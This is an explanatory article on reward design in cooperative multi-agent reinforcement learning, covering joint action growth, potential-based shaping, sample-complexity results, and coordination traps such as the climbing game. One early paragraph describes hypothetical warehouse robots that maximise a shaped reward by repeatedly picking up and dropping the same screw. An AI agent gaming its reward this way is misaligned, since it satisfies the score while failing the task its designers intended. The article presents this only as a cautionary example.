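# Reward design in large multi-agent systems with exponentially growing joint action spaces

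## What is a joint action space, and why does it grow so fast?

A joint action consists of one action from every agent in a team at the same time step, and the joint action space is the set of all joint actions available to the team. The idea belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents (programs, robots, characters in a game) learn by trial and error in a shared world. When n agents each choose among a actions, the team has a^n joint actions, so each additional agent multiplies the number by a. Researchers have long blamed this growth for the difficulty of applying single-agent methods to many agents. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) wrote at the start of *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that single-agent methods "typically fare poorly" on problems such as coordinating autonomous vehicles because the joint action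 space grows exponentially with the number of agents. More recently, researchers have cited the same growth in arguments about rewards, the numbers from which an agent learns how well it is doing.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(u | s), which gives the probability of taking action u in state s. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting the policy based on the rewards.

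The return is the sum of rewards over a whole episode, usually with later rewards discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. It matters more than the next reward alone. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The sum is averaged because both the environment and the policy can be random.

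The designer must therefore express what they want from the agent through the reward, and can choose how much to put in it. In a chess example from *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and only when the game ends. This reward is sparse, meaning it is zero except on rare events, such as completing the task. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a simpler case, the goal-directed task, in which the only non-zero reward comes on reaching a goal state, which ends the episode. By contrast, a dense reward is non-zero at most steps. Sparse rewards are easy to write down but usually hard to learn from, because an agent that never reaches the goal has nothing to learn from. However, language models learn well from sparse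 human feedback, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to the signal being informative and accurate.

The usual fix is reward shaping, in which the designer adds intermediate rewards that lead the agent towards the real one, but this can easily spoil the task. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) imagine warehouse robots that assemble furniture and earn points for picking up screws. After weeks of tuning, the robots maximise their score by repeatedly picking up and dropping the same screw. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) explains more generally that naive shaping can change which policy is optimal, so that the agent learns to do something the designer did not intend.

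One kind of shaping avoids this. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed giving each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough score of how close it is to the goal, and paying the agent for changes in potential. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) sets it out, a move from state s to state s′ earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With γ = 1, a robot that picks up a screw and drops it again loses exactly the extra reward it gained. The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. In the sum of the discounted extra rewards, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving only the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. If the designer sets the potential of every terminal state to zero, the sum is −Φ(start), which is the same for every policy. The extra rewards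 therefore cannot change the ranking of policies, although a poor Φ can slow learning.

### From one agent to a team

The standard model of several agents acting at once is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is cooperative when all the agents receive the same reward. A cooperative Markov game consists of

- n agents, and a set S of states;
- an action set Uᵢ for each agent i;
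- a transition function T(s′ | s, **u**), the probability of moving from s to s′ when the team takes joint action **u** = (u₁, …, uₙ);
- a reward function R(s, **u**), whose value every agent receives;
- a discount factor γ.

The bold **u** means that the next state and the reward depend on the combination of all the agents' actions. The agents choose simultaneously, so none of them can see what the others do before acting.

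R is the team reward, a single number the environment computes from what the whole team did. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with two agents gathering resources. Under a team reward, both gain whenever either one collects something, and both lose a little with every step, so the best plan is to split the field and finish early. If each agent were rewarded only for what it collected itself, it could sometimes do better by first taking the resources nearest its partner, even though the whole job would then take longer.

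Real teams seldom see the full state. A robot has its own camera and not its neighbour's. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, covers this case by adding to the Markov game a set of observations for each agent and a function that gives the probability of each joint observation. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, takes it as the basic model of the field. Each agent i now acts on its own history hᵢ, the record of what it has seen and done so far, through a local policy πᵢ(uᵢ | hᵢ). The local policies together make up the joint policy, and because the agents draw their actions separately, the probabilities multiply:

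π(**u** | **h**) = π₁(u₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(uₙ | hₙ).

The joint policy with the highest expected team reward is the team optimum.

Finding an optimal joint policy is hard even for tiny teams, mainly because each agent's action can depend on everything it has observed so far. Consider two agents with five actions each, two possible observations per step, and an episode of three steps. By Amato's count, each agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories. A deterministic policy must specify an action for each history, so there are 5^7 = 78,125 policies per agent and about 6.1 billion pairs of policies, even though the two agents have only 25 joint actions. Solving a fully observed problem optimally is P-complete, so the work is polynomial in the size of the problem. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential.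 These are worst-case results, and practical methods settle for less than the optimum.

### The product rule

The count of joint actions follows from how the set is built. Suppose a warehouse robot can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. For two robots, write the first robot's five options down the side of a grid and the second robot's along the top. Every cell is a joint action, and there are 5 × 5 = 25. A third robot can combine any of its five options with any of those 25 cells, which makes 125. Each new agent multiplies the total by the size of its own action set, so in general

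|U| = |U₁| × |U₂| × … × |Uₙ|,

and when all n agents have a actions each, this is a^n.

| Agents (n) | Joint actions (5^n) | Numbers in n separate policies, per state (5n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |
| 20 | 95,367,431,640,625 (about 9.5 × 10^13) | 100 |

For a single state of the warehouse, a computer that checked a million joint actions per second would take about ten seconds to check them all for ten robots. For twenty robots, it would take about three years.

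The number of joint actions, a^n, grows exponentially with the number of agents n, but only polynomially with the number of actions per agent a. Giving ten robots ten actions each instead of five multiplies the count by 2^10, or 1,024. Keeping five actions and doubling the team to twenty squares the count, which multiplies it by nearly ten million. Continuous actions lead to the same growth. If each robot sets d continuous motor speeds, a joint action is a point in a space of n × d dimensions, and a grid with k settings per dimension has k^(nd) points.

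The right-hand column of the table is there because describing a joint policy can take far fewer numbers than there are joint actions. In a given state, each agent's policy is a list of a probabilities, one per action. Twenty agents with five actions each have 100 probabilities in all, and multiplying one from each agent's list gives the probability of any of the 95 trillion joint actions. This description can't represent coordinated randomness. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor might do well to both swerve left half the time and both swerve right the other half, but they can't produce that pattern by randomizing independently. At least in principle, this limitation doesn't keep the team from reaching its optimum, since Amato notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic and so requires no randomizing.

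A complete table of what each joint action is worth needs a^n entries per state, one for each joint action, because R(s, **u**) can be any function. The value of "robot 1 north, robot 2 east" need not resemble the value of "robot 1 north, robot 2 west". By comparison, writing down what a team does takes about n × a numbers per state.

### Who has to represent the joint action space?

That depends on how the designer organises the learning, and there are three common arrangements.

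A centralised learner treats the team as one large agent and chooses the whole joint action itself. Any single-agent method will serve. Q-learning, for instance, keeps an estimate Q(s, **u**) of the return from taking joint action **u** in state s and playing well afterwards, and after each step it nudges the estimate towards the reward r plus the best value available next:

Q(s, **u**) ← Q(s, **u**) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, **u**′) − Q(s, **u**) ],

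where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over all joint actions **u**′. The joint action space comes in twice, once as the entries of the table and once as the list that the maximum has to search. This arrangement has the best information, and in Amato's account it can outperform the others for that reason, but it scales worst. Even so, the full list is not strictly unavoidable. A central controller that picks actions one agent at a time, each choice taking account of the earlier ones, considers the sum of the action sets instead of their product, which for twenty robots means 100 options.

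At the opposite extreme, each independent learner runs its own single-agent algorithm on its own history and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Its table Qᵢ(hᵢ, uᵢ) has a entries per history, whatever the size of the team, and no agent represents a joint action. The joint action still determines the reward, so each agent estimates the value of its own action averaged over what its teammates were doing at the time, and that average drifts as the teammates learn. A widely used modern version is IPPO, which gives each agent its own copy of PPO, a standard method that improves a policy by following the gradient of expected return.

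Most current work falls in between, using centralised training with decentralised execution. Training typically takes place in a simulator and may use the observations and actions of the whole team, but the trained policies need only local observations. The centralised part is often a critic, a network used only during training that estimates how well the team is doing and guides the updates to the separate policies.

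Whether such a critic has to represent the joint action space depends on its design. Foerster and colleagues pointed out that a typical network would have one output for each joint action, which they considered impractical to train. Their alternative, COMA, takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of the agent under consideration. For twenty robots, this reduces the number of outputs from 95 trillion to five, while the input grows only linearly with the number of agents and actions. The critic can still evaluate any joint action, one at a time, but it relies on the network to generalise to combinations that were not in its training data. A critic can also leave out the current actions and score only the team's situation, as the critic in MAPPO, the centralised-critic counterpart of IPPO, commonly does.

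Of these arrangements, then, only the centralised learner in its plainest form must list all a^n joint actions.

### Two claims about rewards

In January 2026, Su and colleagues argued for replacing hand-written rewards with objectives in ordinary language, partly because joint action spaces grow so fast. By the product rule, n agents with a actions each have a joint action space of O(a^n). They write that this growth makes reward landscapes "nearly impossible to visualize, debug, or shape effectively" and sparse rewards "exponentially harder to discover".

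A reward landscape is the expected return as a function of all the agents' policies together. Each point on the landscape is a joint policy, and its height is how well the team does with that policy. Learning means climbing, and shaping means changing the terrain so that the climb leads somewhere useful. A milder claim appears elsewhere in the same paper, where growth in both states and actions makes landscapes "increasingly difficult to shape" rather than nearly impossible.

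The claim about landscapes concerns the designer, who has to foresee what a change to the reward will do. The claim about sparse rewards concerns the learners, who have to find the reward before they can learn from it. This second claim is more exact because it specifies a rate. If discovery becomes exponentially harder, each additional agent should multiply the search by some constant factor. Su and colleagues state both claims without conditions, and do not limit them to centralised learners or to tasks in which only a few joint actions are rewarded.

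## When does the number of joint actions make learning hard?

Su and colleagues' claim that sparse rewards become exponentially harder to discover holds for only some rewards, even when the joint action space is the same. It depends on how much a learner can infer from the reward for one joint action about the rewards for the others. The ten warehouse robots, with five actions each and 9,765,625 joint actions, can illustrate this in an episode that lasts a single step, so that there is no future to plan for.

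Suppose that exactly one joint action pays 1, all the others pay 0, and nothing hints at which one wins. The reward is a needle in a haystack. Each failed trial rules out one joint action and leaves the others as likely as before. A team that never repeats a trial is equally likely to hit the winner on any trial from the first to the last, so on average it needs

(a^n + 1) / 2

trials, which is 4,882,813 for ten robots. Every extra robot multiplies the search by about five. A cleverer algorithm can't help, because a failure carries no information except where not to look again.

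Now suppose instead that the team reward is a sum of separate contributions, r₁(u₁) + … + rₙ(uₙ), with no noise. The team plays any joint action as a baseline. Then one robot at a time tries each of its four other actions while its nine teammates repeat theirs, and the change in the team reward is exactly what that switch is worth. After

n(a − 1) + 1

trials, or 41 for ten robots, the team knows the best action for every robot. It can put these together into the best joint action, which it may never have tried. Twenty robots need 81 trials, against about 48 trillion for the needle. With noise, the team has to repeat its trials and average them, but the total still grows only polynomially with the number of robots.

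### Counting interactions

Most rewards lie somewhere between a needle and a sum, and there is an exact way to say where. Pick a baseline action for each robot, such as staying put. Any one-step reward, however tangled, then splits into

R(**u**) = c + Σ fᵢ(uᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(uᵢ, uⱼ) + … + f₁…ₙ(u₁, …, uₙ).

Here c is the reward when every robot stays put, fᵢ is the effect of robot i acting alone, and fᵢⱼ is the effect of robots i and j acting together minus their two separate effects. Terms for larger groups are defined the same way, and a term is zero whenever any robot in it stays put. For example, suppose the team loses 1 point when a robot lifts a heavy crate alone and gains 10 when two robots lift it together. Each single effect is −1, so the pair effect is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

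A term of order k involves k robots. There are C(n, k) ways to choose them, and each robot has a − 1 actions other than its baseline, so the terms of order k contain C(n, k)(a − 1)^k numbers. By the binomial theorem, the total over all orders is (1 + (a − 1))^n = a^n. The expansion of an arbitrary reward therefore needs as many numbers as there are joint actions. It needs far fewer when the high-order terms are zero, as the counts for ten robots with five actions show.

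| Order of interaction (k) | Numbers of this order | Numbers up to this order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (single robots) | 40 | 41 |
| 2 (pairs) | 720 | 761 |
| 3 (triples) | 7,680 | 8,441 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 62,201 |
| 10 (whole team) | 1,048,576 | 9,765,625 |

The last column also gives the number of noiseless trials that suffice if the team knows that no higher-order interactions exist. To measure everything up to pairs, the team tries every joint action in which at most two robots leave their baseline. There are 761 of these for ten robots and 3,121 for twenty, so doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of trials. In general, if interactions stop at order k, the number of trials grows like n^k.

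The needle reward, which only one joint action earns, is the opposite extreme. If every robot departs from its baseline action in that joint action, the expansion's only non-zero term is tenth-order. Measuring every term up to third order (the single, pair and triple effects) would therefore give 8,441 zeros.

Real tasks can still be hard for two reasons. First, finding the best joint action can be NP-hard even when every pair effect is known, so having enough data doesn't remove the computational difficulty. Second, a reward that is simple at each step can still produce a complicated return over an episode, because the next state depends on every agent's action. For example, robots that earn points only for their own deliveries can still block each other's aisles. Value decomposition, which splits the team's value into per-agent parts, assumes that these interactions stay mild.

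### The curse of multiagency

Theorists study the same problem over whole episodes. They measure sample complexity, the number of episodes or simulator queries a learner needs before its joint policy comes within a tolerance ε of the target. When that number grows exponentially with the number of agents, they call this the curse of multiagency.

The most direct way of learning a game needs more samples as the number of joint actions grows. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that queries a simulator many times for every combination of state, time step and joint action, uses the samples to estimate how the game behaves, and then solves the estimated game. With S states and H steps per episode, it needs on the order of SH⁴a^n/ε² samples, since every joint action needs its own estimate. At first, algorithms that had to explore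 without a simulator did no better. The best method for games with many players in 2021, by Liu and colleagues, needed a number of episodes proportional to the product of all the agents' action counts.

Later that year, *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the product with the size of the largest single action set. In its decentralised algorithm, every agent sees the state but only its own actions and rewards. For each state and time step, the agent keeps an estimate V of its own return from there on, a count of visits, and a probability for each of its own actions. V starts at the highest possible value, and the action probabilities start equal. On each visit, the agent does the following.

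1. It draws an action from its current probabilities, then observes its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves its estimate towards what it has just seen, V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α(r + V(s′) + β), where V(s′) is the estimate for the following time step. The learning rate α shrinks with the number of visits. So does β, a bonus that keeps the estimates for rarely visited states high.
3. It passes the action and its result, r + V(s′), to an adversarial bandit algorithm, which returns new action probabilities for that state and step.

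The third step matters most. An adversarial bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options and receives only the payoff of the one it chose. Over time, it is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best fixed option in hindsight, however the payoffs change from round to round. Teammates' shifting behaviour affects an agent only by changing its payoffs, so the guarantee still holds. The maximum shortfall from the best fixed option depends on the number of options the agent has, which is five for a warehouse robot in a team of any size. The agent also doesn't need the joint-action table of centralised Q-learning, because V has only one entry per state.

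After training, the agents replay the probabilities from a randomly chosen earlier visit to each state instead of using their final ones, and a shared random seed makes them all pick the same visit. This lets the team produce the coordinated randomness that the two robots in the corridor lacked. Storing an arbitrary pattern of this kind would take a^n numbers per state and step, but the agents need to store only their own past probabilities, whose number grows with the sum of the action counts.

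Jin and colleagues proved that on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, where A is the largest number of actions any one agent has. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of agents. For ten robots with five actions each, it contains a factor of 5 instead of 9,765,625, the number of joint actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) likewise reports that the joint count is about two million times the per-agent count for ten agents.

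### An equilibrium can fall short of the team optimum

V-learning copes with ten robots almost as easily as with two because it only has to learn a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint policy (possibly with shared randomness) from which no agent can gain by switching alone to another policy. This equilibrium need not include the best joint action. Finding a single good joint action among 9,765,625 would take any algorithm millions of trials. With a stricter bandit algorithm, V-learning can also reach a correlated equilibrium, in which an agent has no reason to deviate even after learning which action the joint policy has drawn for it, but this multiplies the number of samples needed by a further factor of A.

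Almost every joint action in the needle game is such an equilibrium. If two or more robots have the wrong action, the team earns nothing, and no robot can change that by itself. The only joint actions that aren't equilibria are the 40 with exactly one robot out of place. The other 9,765,585 are equilibria, and all but one of them are worth zero. A learner that settles on a zero-reward equilibrium still satisfies its guarantee. With the additive reward, any robot that isn't playing its best action can gain by switching to it, so reaching an equilibrium means reaching the team optimum.

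*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives an example with only two agents, who share the same interests, in which an equilibrium joint policy can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal one. It also presents a decentralised algorithm that leads to team-optimal policies where they exist. The needle game implies that no such algorithm can be fast for every reward.

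Even agents that know all the payoffs can miss the optimum. In an example from the survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two agents each have two actions and earn 2 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The two solutions are equally good, so unless something coordinates the choice between them, the agents may aim for different solutions, choose the same action and earn 0.

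In general games, where players' payoffs may differ, an equilibrium guarantee is weak by itself. Efficient methods can compute some coarse correlated equilibrium, but *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) shows that in games with many players and a compact description, it is NP-hard to compute one with a higher total payoff than the worst such equilibrium.

### What theorists have added since V-learning

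The difficulty of learning depends as much on the choice of equilibrium as on the choice of algorithm. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents randomise independently. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) cites earlier proof that learning even an approximate Nash equilibrium takes exponentially many samples in the worst case. This holds even when the game lasts one step, every player has only two actions, and the payoffs contain no noise.

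That bound applies to games in which agents' interests may conflict. For Markov potential games, which include every team with a shared reward, Song and colleagues found an algorithm that learns an approximate Nash equilibrium with a number of episodes proportional to the sum of the action counts. It uses single-agent learning to improve one agent's policy at a time while the others' policies stay fixed. In a team, each improvement raises the shared return, which is bounded, so the process must stop at a point where no agent can improve alone. In the needle game, that could be almost any joint action. Finding a team's optimum can therefore still take exponentially many samples.

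Much of the later work fixed practical defects of V-learning. Its output depends on the history of play, not just the current state, which *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent RL in Markov Games With a Generative Model* (2022) lists as a drawback. That paper introduced Q-FTRL, an algorithm that queries a simulator adaptively, concentrating on the joint actions most informative for each agent. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) extended the approach to problems with too many states for a table, where a formula with adjustable weights has to estimate the values. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) then made the dependence on the number of actions per agent logarithmic. In both papers, each agent has its own formula for its own values. Earlier methods fitted one formula to the whole team's joint actions, which usually reintroduced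 the curse of multiagency.

By November 2026, the theory of learning equilibria was close to complete for small state spaces. Chen and colleagues report that the direct method scales with the product of the agents' action counts and Q-FTRL with their sum, while the best lower bound scales with the largest count. For ten robots with five actions each, these are 9,765,625, 50 and 5. V-learning already scales with the largest count, but it scales worse than Q-FTRL with episode length. Nobody has yet shown that one algorithm can combine V-learning's scaling with actions and Q-FTRL's scaling with episode length, though Chen and colleagues conjecture that it is possible. *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026) obtains a correlated equilibrium from the agents' local histories, using a number of episodes proportional to the square of the largest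 action set's size, the same dependence that Jin and colleagues obtained five years earlier.

In robust learning, which prepares agents for an environment that differs somewhat from the one they trained in, the number of samples needed depends heavily on how the environment is allowed to vary. Earlier algorithms let it vary separately for every joint action, and they needed samples in proportion to the product of the agents' action counts or worse. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) instead lets it vary for each agent's own action, averaged over what the others do, which reduces the dependence from the product of the action counts to their sum. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) extends this approach to very large state spaces. In its comparison of existing methods, only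 algorithms that use the per-agent formulation avoid sample requirements that grow exponentially with the number of agents.

*On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives more general conditions under which the number of samples needed for a correlated equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of agents, along with cases in which its method of avoiding exponential growth must fail. Good data can also replace structure. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) shows that a learner starting from recordings of players already in a Nash equilibrium needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of agents, even though finding such an equilibrium from scratch can take exponentially many.

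### Two agents can already be too many

All of these results assume that every agent sees the state. When agents have only local observations, a problem can be intractable even with a tiny joint action space. With one partially observing agent, the problem is PSPACE-complete and probably takes exponential time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proves the result Amato gives for Dec-POMDPs, that the problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents from two upwards. It therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm and most likely takes doubly exponential time.

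The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether a square grid can be completely tiled, given a set of tile types and rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. In the two-agent version, the environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its position. They score 0 if the two tiles could belong to the same valid tiling and −1 if not. For instance, they must name the same tile if they are shown the same position. The agents can be sure of scoring 0 only if they have agreed on a complete valid tiling beforehand, so deciding whether they can do this is as hard as the puzzle.

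With ten tile types there are only 100 joint actions, and the agents make one real choice per episode. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, revealing the positions takes 40 steps. But each agent's policy has to specify a tile for each of the 1,048,576 positions, and the two policies have to fit together across the whole grid. As in Amato's count of policies, the difficulty comes from the number of things an agent might have observed.

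These are worst cases, and structure can help here too. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) sorts decentralised problems into classes whose complexity ranges from NEXP to P, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for two useful kinds of goal-directed task. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) studies agents with partial observations and decoupled dynamics, meaning that one agent's actions don't affect how another's part of the state changes. Its target is again an equilibrium, and the number of samples it requires grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of agents when the problem's other features are held fixed.

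### Centralised learning in practice

Worst-case proofs don't show how much a^n hinders learning in the networks people train. In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, de Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025) noted that researchers often cite the growth as a reason to avoid centralised learning but seldom test whether it justifies doing so. They compared a centralised learner, which used PPO to choose the whole joint action, with independent learners using IPPO.

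The first experiments used one-step games in which a table gives the team's payoff for every joint action. One was the climbing game, a classic two-player game in which near misses of the best outcome are penalized. The other two were array games built for the study, which allow any number of agents and actions. The shadowed-equilibrium game keeps the climbing game's trap, in which a safe but inferior equilibrium draws independent learners away from the optimum, while the needle-in-a-haystack game tests exploration. Teams had two to seven agents with two to eight actions each, and training lasted 1, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps.

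Given enough steps, the centralised learner escaped the trap in both the climbing game and the shadowed-equilibrium game, reaching the true optimum and beating the independent learners. In the needle game the two approaches explored about equally well. This fits the arithmetic above, because a learner that represents every joint action has no useful reward to record until the agents find the needle. Among the independent learners, those that stored their policies as tables explored better in the larger games than those with neural networks, possibly because they had fewer parameters to fit.

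Centralised learning won in games small enough to search exhaustively, which limits what we can conclude from the result. The largest game, with seven agents and eight actions each, has 2,097,152 joint actions, and it is the only one in the grid with more joint actions than the smallest training budget has steps. With 200 million steps, a learner could try every joint action in that game about 95 times.

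De Kock and colleagues then tested three standard benchmarks with many steps per episode, training for 50 million steps on each task. The centralised learner remained competitive in Level-Based Foraging, where three or four agents collect food on a grid. It fell behind in Robotic Warehouse, where two or four robots fetch shelves for a sparse reward, and in SMAX, a StarCraft-like combat game with teams of about five. They attribute this to poor sample efficiency and high memory use, and conclude that central controllers are effective only at small scale.

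The memory problem was most severe in SMAX. A policy network that chooses the whole joint action needs one output for each possible joint action, and five units with about ten actions each have about 100,000 joint actions. This design is not feasible for larger battles. *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (2024) estimates that one StarCraft task, with 27 units against 30, has about 10^42 joint actions. Planning methods for tasks of that size sample a few joint actions and search among those.

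However, the number of joint actions does not explain the warehouse result well. In the standard versions of these benchmarks, a warehouse robot has five actions and a forager has six, so four robots have 625 joint actions and four foragers have 1,296. Yet the centralised learner coped with foraging and struggled in the warehouse. The warehouse's sparse reward is a more likely cause. A robot has to complete a long sequence of correct moves before the team receives any reward, which would be difficult even for a robot working alone.

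## Why is a many-agent reward hard to picture and shape?

A team reward is hard to shape when one agent's best action depends on what many others do at the same time. Each agent learns from the reward averaged over its teammates' current behaviour, which can lead it away from the team optimum. An additive reward has just as many joint actions but leads every agent toward the team optimum, so the size of the joint action space, which Su and colleagues blame, doesn't cause the difficulty by itself.

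### One landscape, many slices

For a one-step game, the landscape has the formula

J(π₁, …, πₙ) = Σ R(**u**) × π₁(u₁) × … × πₙ(uₙ),

where the sum runs over all joint actions **u**. Each reward counts in proportion to the probability that the team picks that joint action. When every policy is deterministic, only one term survives, and J is the reward for that joint action. The a^n joint actions are therefore the corners of the landscape, and the height anywhere else is a weighted average of the corners, so no point is higher than the best corner.

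The landscape has n(a − 1) dimensions, or 40 for the ten warehouse robots, because each agent's probabilities must sum to 1. An independent learner can move only along its own a − 1 dimensions. Its rewards for action uᵢ average out to

Qᵢ(uᵢ) = Σ R(uᵢ, **u**₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(uⱼ),

where **u**₋ᵢ is a combination of its teammates' actions, the sum runs over all such combinations, and the product runs over the teammates j. Fulda and Ventura (2007), in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, call this aliasing, because many joint actions with different rewards register with the agent as a single action of its own. For a warehouse robot in a team of ten, each of its five averages blends 1,953,125 joint actions. While the teammates' policies stay fixed, the robot's slice of the landscape is a plain slope, rising towards whichever action has the highest average.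 When a teammate changes its policy, the slope tilts.

### The climbing game

The standard example of a misleading slope is the climbing game, which has only nine joint actions. Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced it in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the pair of actions.

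| First agent's action | Second agent plays a | Second agent plays b | Second agent plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team does best when both agents play a. But if they start by choosing at random, the first agent's average reward is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. The second agent's averages are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore drift towards c, and playing it together gives a reward of 5.

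The agents don't stay there, because with its partner on c, the first can get 6 by switching to b, and the second can then get 7 by switching to b too. They stop at 7 because either agent would lose by switching alone. Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners followed this path. Agents that could observe their partner's actions, and so kept a value for each of the nine joint actions, did little better because they still chose their own action by averaging over what they expected the partner to do. The centralised learner that de Kock and colleagues tested avoids this problem because it chooses the joint action directly.

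Even if the second agent usually plays *a*, the first agent may do better with *c* than with *a*. For example, if the second agent plays *a* two-thirds of the time and *b* the rest, *a* is worth −2.67 to the first agent on average, and *c* is worth 0.

Researchers have two names for what goes wrong. The first, a *shadowed equilibrium*, is a property of the game. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) defines a joint policy as shadowing an equilibrium if the worst return a single agent can cause by deviating is lower from the equilibrium than from that joint policy. In the climbing game, a single agent deviating from the optimum, (a, a), can bring the return down to −30, while one deviating from (c, c) can bring it no lower than 0. So (c, c) shadows the optimum, even though it isn't an equilibrium itself.

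The resulting learning failure is called *relative overgeneralisation*. Agents settle on an inferior equilibrium because its actions do better on average when teammates act arbitrarily. This can happen even without penalties. In a game from *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016), two agents each choose a, b or c. The reward is 10 if both choose a, 0 if only one does, and between 5 and 7 if neither does. With a partner who chooses at random, a, b and c average 3.33, 3.67 and 4.33 respectively, so the action needed to get 10 has the lowest average reward.

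Wei and Luke also write that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. This is true for two agents that start at random, but in larger teams two actions are enough.

### How the trap grows with the team

Suppose n robots each choose between A, joining a lift that needs every robot, and B, tidying a shelf. The team's reward is 10 if all choose A; otherwise, it is 1/n for each robot that chooses B. If all choose B, the reward is therefore 1, whatever the team's size. All choosing A and all choosing B are both equilibria.

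If each teammate chooses A with probability p, a robot adds 10p^(n−1) to the expected reward by choosing A and 1/n by choosing B. It gains from A only when

10p^(n−1) > 1/n.

| Robots (n) | Value of A when p = 0.5 | Value of B | p above which A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.156 | 0.143 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.078 | 0.125 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
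| 100 | about 10^−29 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Starting from p = 0.5, the same learning rule leads teams of up to seven robots to the reward of 10 but leads larger teams to the reward of 1.

In a large team, exploration alone can undo a good policy. Suppose a hundred robots have learned to choose A, but each still tries B one time in ten. Then p is 0.9, which is below the threshold of 0.93, so every robot now learns to prefer B. Ten robots exploring at the same rate would still learn to prefer A. Matignon and colleagues call the underlying problem alter-exploration. When each agent explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.1, this chance is 65% with ten agents and 99.997% with a hundred.

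The 2^n joint actions do not cause the effect by themselves, because a small change to the reward removes it without changing their number. In the changed version, the lift needs only pairs of robots. The 10 points are split equally among all the pairs, and each pair adds its share when both members choose A. The reward is still 10 if all choose A and 1 if all choose B. A robot choosing A now adds 20p/n, which is more than 1/n whenever p is above 0.05, whether there are two robots or a hundred. In the earlier expansion, the original reward has a single interaction of order n that favours A, while every lower-order term favours B. The pairwise version has no interaction above order two. Su and colleagues' claim about shaping fits rewards like the original much better than rewards like the pairwise version.

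### A bonus works if the designer knows the answer

The original lifting game is easy to repair by adding 2/n to the team's reward for each robot that chooses A, which makes A better than B whatever the others do. Fulda and Ventura list this as one way to prevent such problems by controlling the task, since an agent with a dominant strategy (one that is best against any behaviour) can't be misled by its teammates. Potential-based shaping would be safe here but useless, because in a one-step game it adds the same amount to every joint action.

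However, the designer has to know to reward A. If the lift were broken and the 10 points didn't exist, the same bonus would move the team from all B, which earns 1 under the original reward, to all A, which earns 0. With two actions the designer might guess right, but the ten warehouse robots have 9,765,625 possible joint actions, and a designer who could name the best one would have little need for training. Designers usually have partial knowledge. For example, they may know that heavy crates need two robots without knowing which two should go, or when.

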